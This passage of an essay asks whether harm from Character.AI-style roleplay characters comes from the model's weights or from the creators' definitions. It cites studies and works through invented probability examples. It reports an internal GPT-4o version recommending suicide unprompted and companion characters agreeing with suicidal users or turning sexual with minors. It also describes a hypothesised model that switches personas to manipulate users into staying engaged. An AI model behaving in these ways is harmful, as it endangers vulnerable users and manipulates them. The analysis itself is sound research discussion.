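A model that can play any character is more like a pianist who can play any piece than like a typewriter, which adds no words of its own. If an audience asks for a funeral march, the audience has chosen the sad piece. If it asks only for "something nice" and the pianist plays a funeral march every night, the pianist has a tendency towards funeral marches, however many other pieces he knows. Likewise, what a model does with the parts of a character that nobody specified is a disposition, even if the model is able to play any character.

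The argument would also excuse too much. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used for internal tests and had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. Presumably it could also have played a virtuous character if told to, but the recommendations would still be a feature of how the model behaves.

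Models also play some characters better than others. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models less convincing as villains and morally ambiguous characters. Marks and colleagues describe tendencies that persist even when a model is not answering as an assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between posing a dice problem and asking for help with poisoning a city's water, and had it continue the user's words rather than write the assistant's reply. It wrote the coin result that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Over many variants of the test, the version without post-training was usually close to 50-50. Post-training had evidently left a preference in the weights that also affected text outside the assistant's replies.

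Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, tried to measure how much of a character's behaviour comes from the model. They took 40 stories and scripts, stopped each one partway through, and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, they compared its action with what the model did after they removed the persona, leaving only facts such as the character's name, location and memories. They describe each choice with a simple relation:

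P(action) ∝ persona's call for the action × model's willingness to produce it

Suppose the sailor tells a possessive Orla that he has to leave, and her persona multiplies the odds that she begs him to stay rather than says goodbye by nine (an invented number). If the model's own odds are 9 to 1 for an ordinary goodbye, the two cancel out and Orla begs half the time. If the model's own odds are even, she begs 90 per cent of the time, so the same definition gives a much clingier Orla on the second model.

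The persona changed how forcefully a character acted at fewer than one in five decision points. At about three in four, the model's default action was already within the range that the persona allowed. Where the default and the persona differed, the default was usually more cautious. The stories drifted towards cooler relationships and unresolved conflicts, whatever their original plots. A model can therefore carry the same tendency into dozens of unrelated characters.

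The tendency was towards caution, so this result does not straightforwardly favour Character.AI's critics. When a persona called for crossing a line, for example by threats or deception, the character did so about four times in five on five of the six models. If Character.AI's models behaved similarly, a character's threats against a user would be due in large part to its definition. However, Zhang and colleagues measured how hard a character pushes and counted giving way as the mildest action, so caution in this sense is not the same as safety. A character playing a friend would count as mild if it gave way when a teenager explained why life is not worth living, but that response would be very dangerous. Liao and colleagues' "Best Friend" did much of its harm by agreeing with suicidal users.

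The typewriter argument works best for a model that becomes cruel only when a definition explicitly demands it. Even then, the lack of a disposition to refuse is a fact about the model's weights. But a critic who has evidence only of that lack should not claim that the model tends toward cruelty.

### Three signs that the weights contribute more

The less a character's definition implies harmful behavior, the more of that behavior the model must have supplied. This depends on the definition's meaning, not its length, since the single word "demon" implies a great deal of harmful behavior and "boyfriend" does not. A researcher could shorten a definition line by line and note when the harmful replies stop. If they continue when only a name and "a kind friend" are left, the creator's text explains very little of the harm.

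The harm should also depend on what the user says, and there is some evidence of this from Character.AI. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* tested the "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend" characters and found harmful replies most concentrated in one category of response to high-risk messages. Within that category, 60.3 per cent of replies to messages expressing risky intent were harmful, compared with 34.6 per cent of replies to messages expressing harmful beliefs. These rates apply only to that category, but they suggest that a short, fairly neutral character description was enough to produce harmful replies when the user's message was itself dangerous, which is when a service most needs to reply safely.

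Harm that appears in many unrelated characters also suggests a shared cause. If a pirate, a teacher and a best friend all ask users to stay away from other people, three creators probably didn't each write that into their definitions independently. But as with the characters that turned sexual with Juliana Peralta, the shared cause may not be the model. This evidence is much stronger when different users get the same behaviour from characters whose full definitions are known.

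Marks and colleagues describe how this could happen without any character being designed to manipulate people. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between personas until one holds the user's attention. No single persona needs to have engagement as its aim, because selecting among them produces the same effect. They present this as a possibility, not something they have observed. On Character.AI, a character's definition would stop a pirate from becoming a princess, but the model could still make the pirate more affectionate whenever affection kept people talking.

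The strongest sign that the disposition resides in the model is harm that neither the character's text nor the user asked for. The clearest example is the internal version of GPT-4o that recommended suicide. Setzer's teacher character, Mrs. Barnes, may be another, if her hidden definition did not call for sexual content. A user who confesses loneliness has not asked for harm, even though the confession makes certain replies more likely. But a single unrequested reply could be a rare accident, so the frequency of such replies also matters.

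These signs can conflict. If a character is written to encourage suicide, a reply that does so isn't uninvited, even if a single line of text was enough to produce it. That reply would be good evidence that the model lacks a limit, but poor evidence that it brings up suicide by itself. When unrelated characters with harmless definitions all produce uninvited harmful replies, it becomes very difficult to blame the people who wrote the characters.

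### What a harmful chat shows when a user wrote the character

A harmful chat with a user-written character is still evidence about the model, though usually weaker evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks a service is equally likely to run a careful model or a careless one. The investigator tests two definitions of a character named Orla. One says that she is a friendly lighthouse keeper, and the other tells her to be cruel to anyone who confides in her.

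| Invented chance that a chat contains a harmful reply | Careful model | Careless model |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly definition | 1% | 20% |
| Definition that asks for harm | 30% | 90% |

If friendly Orla gives a harmful reply, it is 20 times as likely to have come from the careless model as from the other, so the probability that the service uses the careless model rises from 50 per cent to 20 / (20 + 1), or about 95 per cent.

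If Orla gives a harmful reply after the user has told her to be cruel, the probability that the model is the careless one rises only to 90 / (90 + 30), or 75 per cent. The user's request explains some of the harm, but the reply is still evidence of carelessness because the careful model would have refused more often. If Orla refuses to be cruel, the probability falls to 10 / (10 + 70), or 12.5 per cent, so a refusal under pressure is quite strong evidence in the company's favour.

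The result depends on how the careful model responds to a harmful definition. If it also followed the definition 90 per cent of the time, a harmful reply from cruel Orla would not help to distinguish the two models. Anyone who cites a user-written villain as evidence against Character.AI therefore needs to show that a better model would have behaved differently with the same text.

In many real cases the definition is hidden. Suppose one definition in ten includes a request for harm. The overall chance of a harmful reply is then 3.9 per cent on the careful model (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%) and 27 per cent on the careless one (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90%). A harmful reply with an unknown definition raises the probability that the model is the careless one to about 87 per cent.

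The same figures show how the authorship defence could be right about one service and wrong about another. Definitions that ask for harm account for about 77 per cent of the harmful chats on the careful model, but only a third on the careless one. The company could check this by counting, from its own records, how many of the characters in harmful chats had definitions that asked for the harm.

Publishing only selected chats can weaken even the best evidence. If the investigator runs 100 chats with friendly Orla and publishes only the worst, the careful model has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.99^100, if the chats are independent), and the careless model is almost certain to produce one. The published chat therefore raises the probability that the model is careless from 50 to only about 61 per cent, instead of 95. A harmful transcript is much more informative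 if its publisher also reports how many chats were run.

### Why the location does not settle the blame

Suppose a diner tells a cook that she is allergic to peanuts, and he puts peanuts in her soup anyway. The disposition to react is in her body, but the cook is to blame because he knew what would happen and could easily have left them out. If nobody had told him, and he had no reason to ask, the cause would be the same but he would deserve much less blame.

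A harmful character can be judged in the same way. Even if the disposition resided entirely in a creator's text, Character.AI could be at fault for giving a child access to text it knew was dangerous. A disposition could also reside in the weights without anyone having reason to expect it. OpenAI did not know that its internal model recommended suicide unprompted until its researchers came across the behaviour. A developer in that position is not to blame for failing to act on something it could not have known, but it may be to blame for releasing a model without checking for harmful behaviour.

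Character.AI could have foreseen the general danger quite early. In May 2023, the month after Setzer downloaded the app, Shanahan and colleagues warned that a vulnerable user who saw a chatbot as having human desires and feelings would be open to "all sorts of emotional manipulation". They pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February had told users that it loved them. They also wrote that harm to a user is just as real when the chatbot is only playing a role. The company did not need to understand personas inside a model to foresee that some users would become attached to characters.

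No one could have expected Character.AI to use activation capping in 2023, because Lu and colleagues did not publish the method until 2026. But the company did have access to its own models' activations, which no creator has, and it could have used simpler measures such as age checks and crisis messages. Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that stronger limits need not end roleplay. With capping, Qwen still played a criminal information broker, but it refused unethical requests or suggested lawful alternatives.

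Creators differ in how much harm they can foresee. Someone who tells a character to encourage suicide can expect harm if a distressed person finds that character, but someone who creates one by entering "Daenerys" and a line about dragons has much less reason to expect harm. That second creator also cannot see or change how the model will treat a 14-year-old months later.

Beckmann and Butlin also raise the possibility that people may one day want to hold AI systems responsible for their own actions. They consider whether the right individual to hold responsible would be the model in a single conversation, a persona within that conversation or a persona that recurs across many. If Daenerys counted as an individual, blaming her would not excuse the people who wrote her, trained the model or offered her to children.
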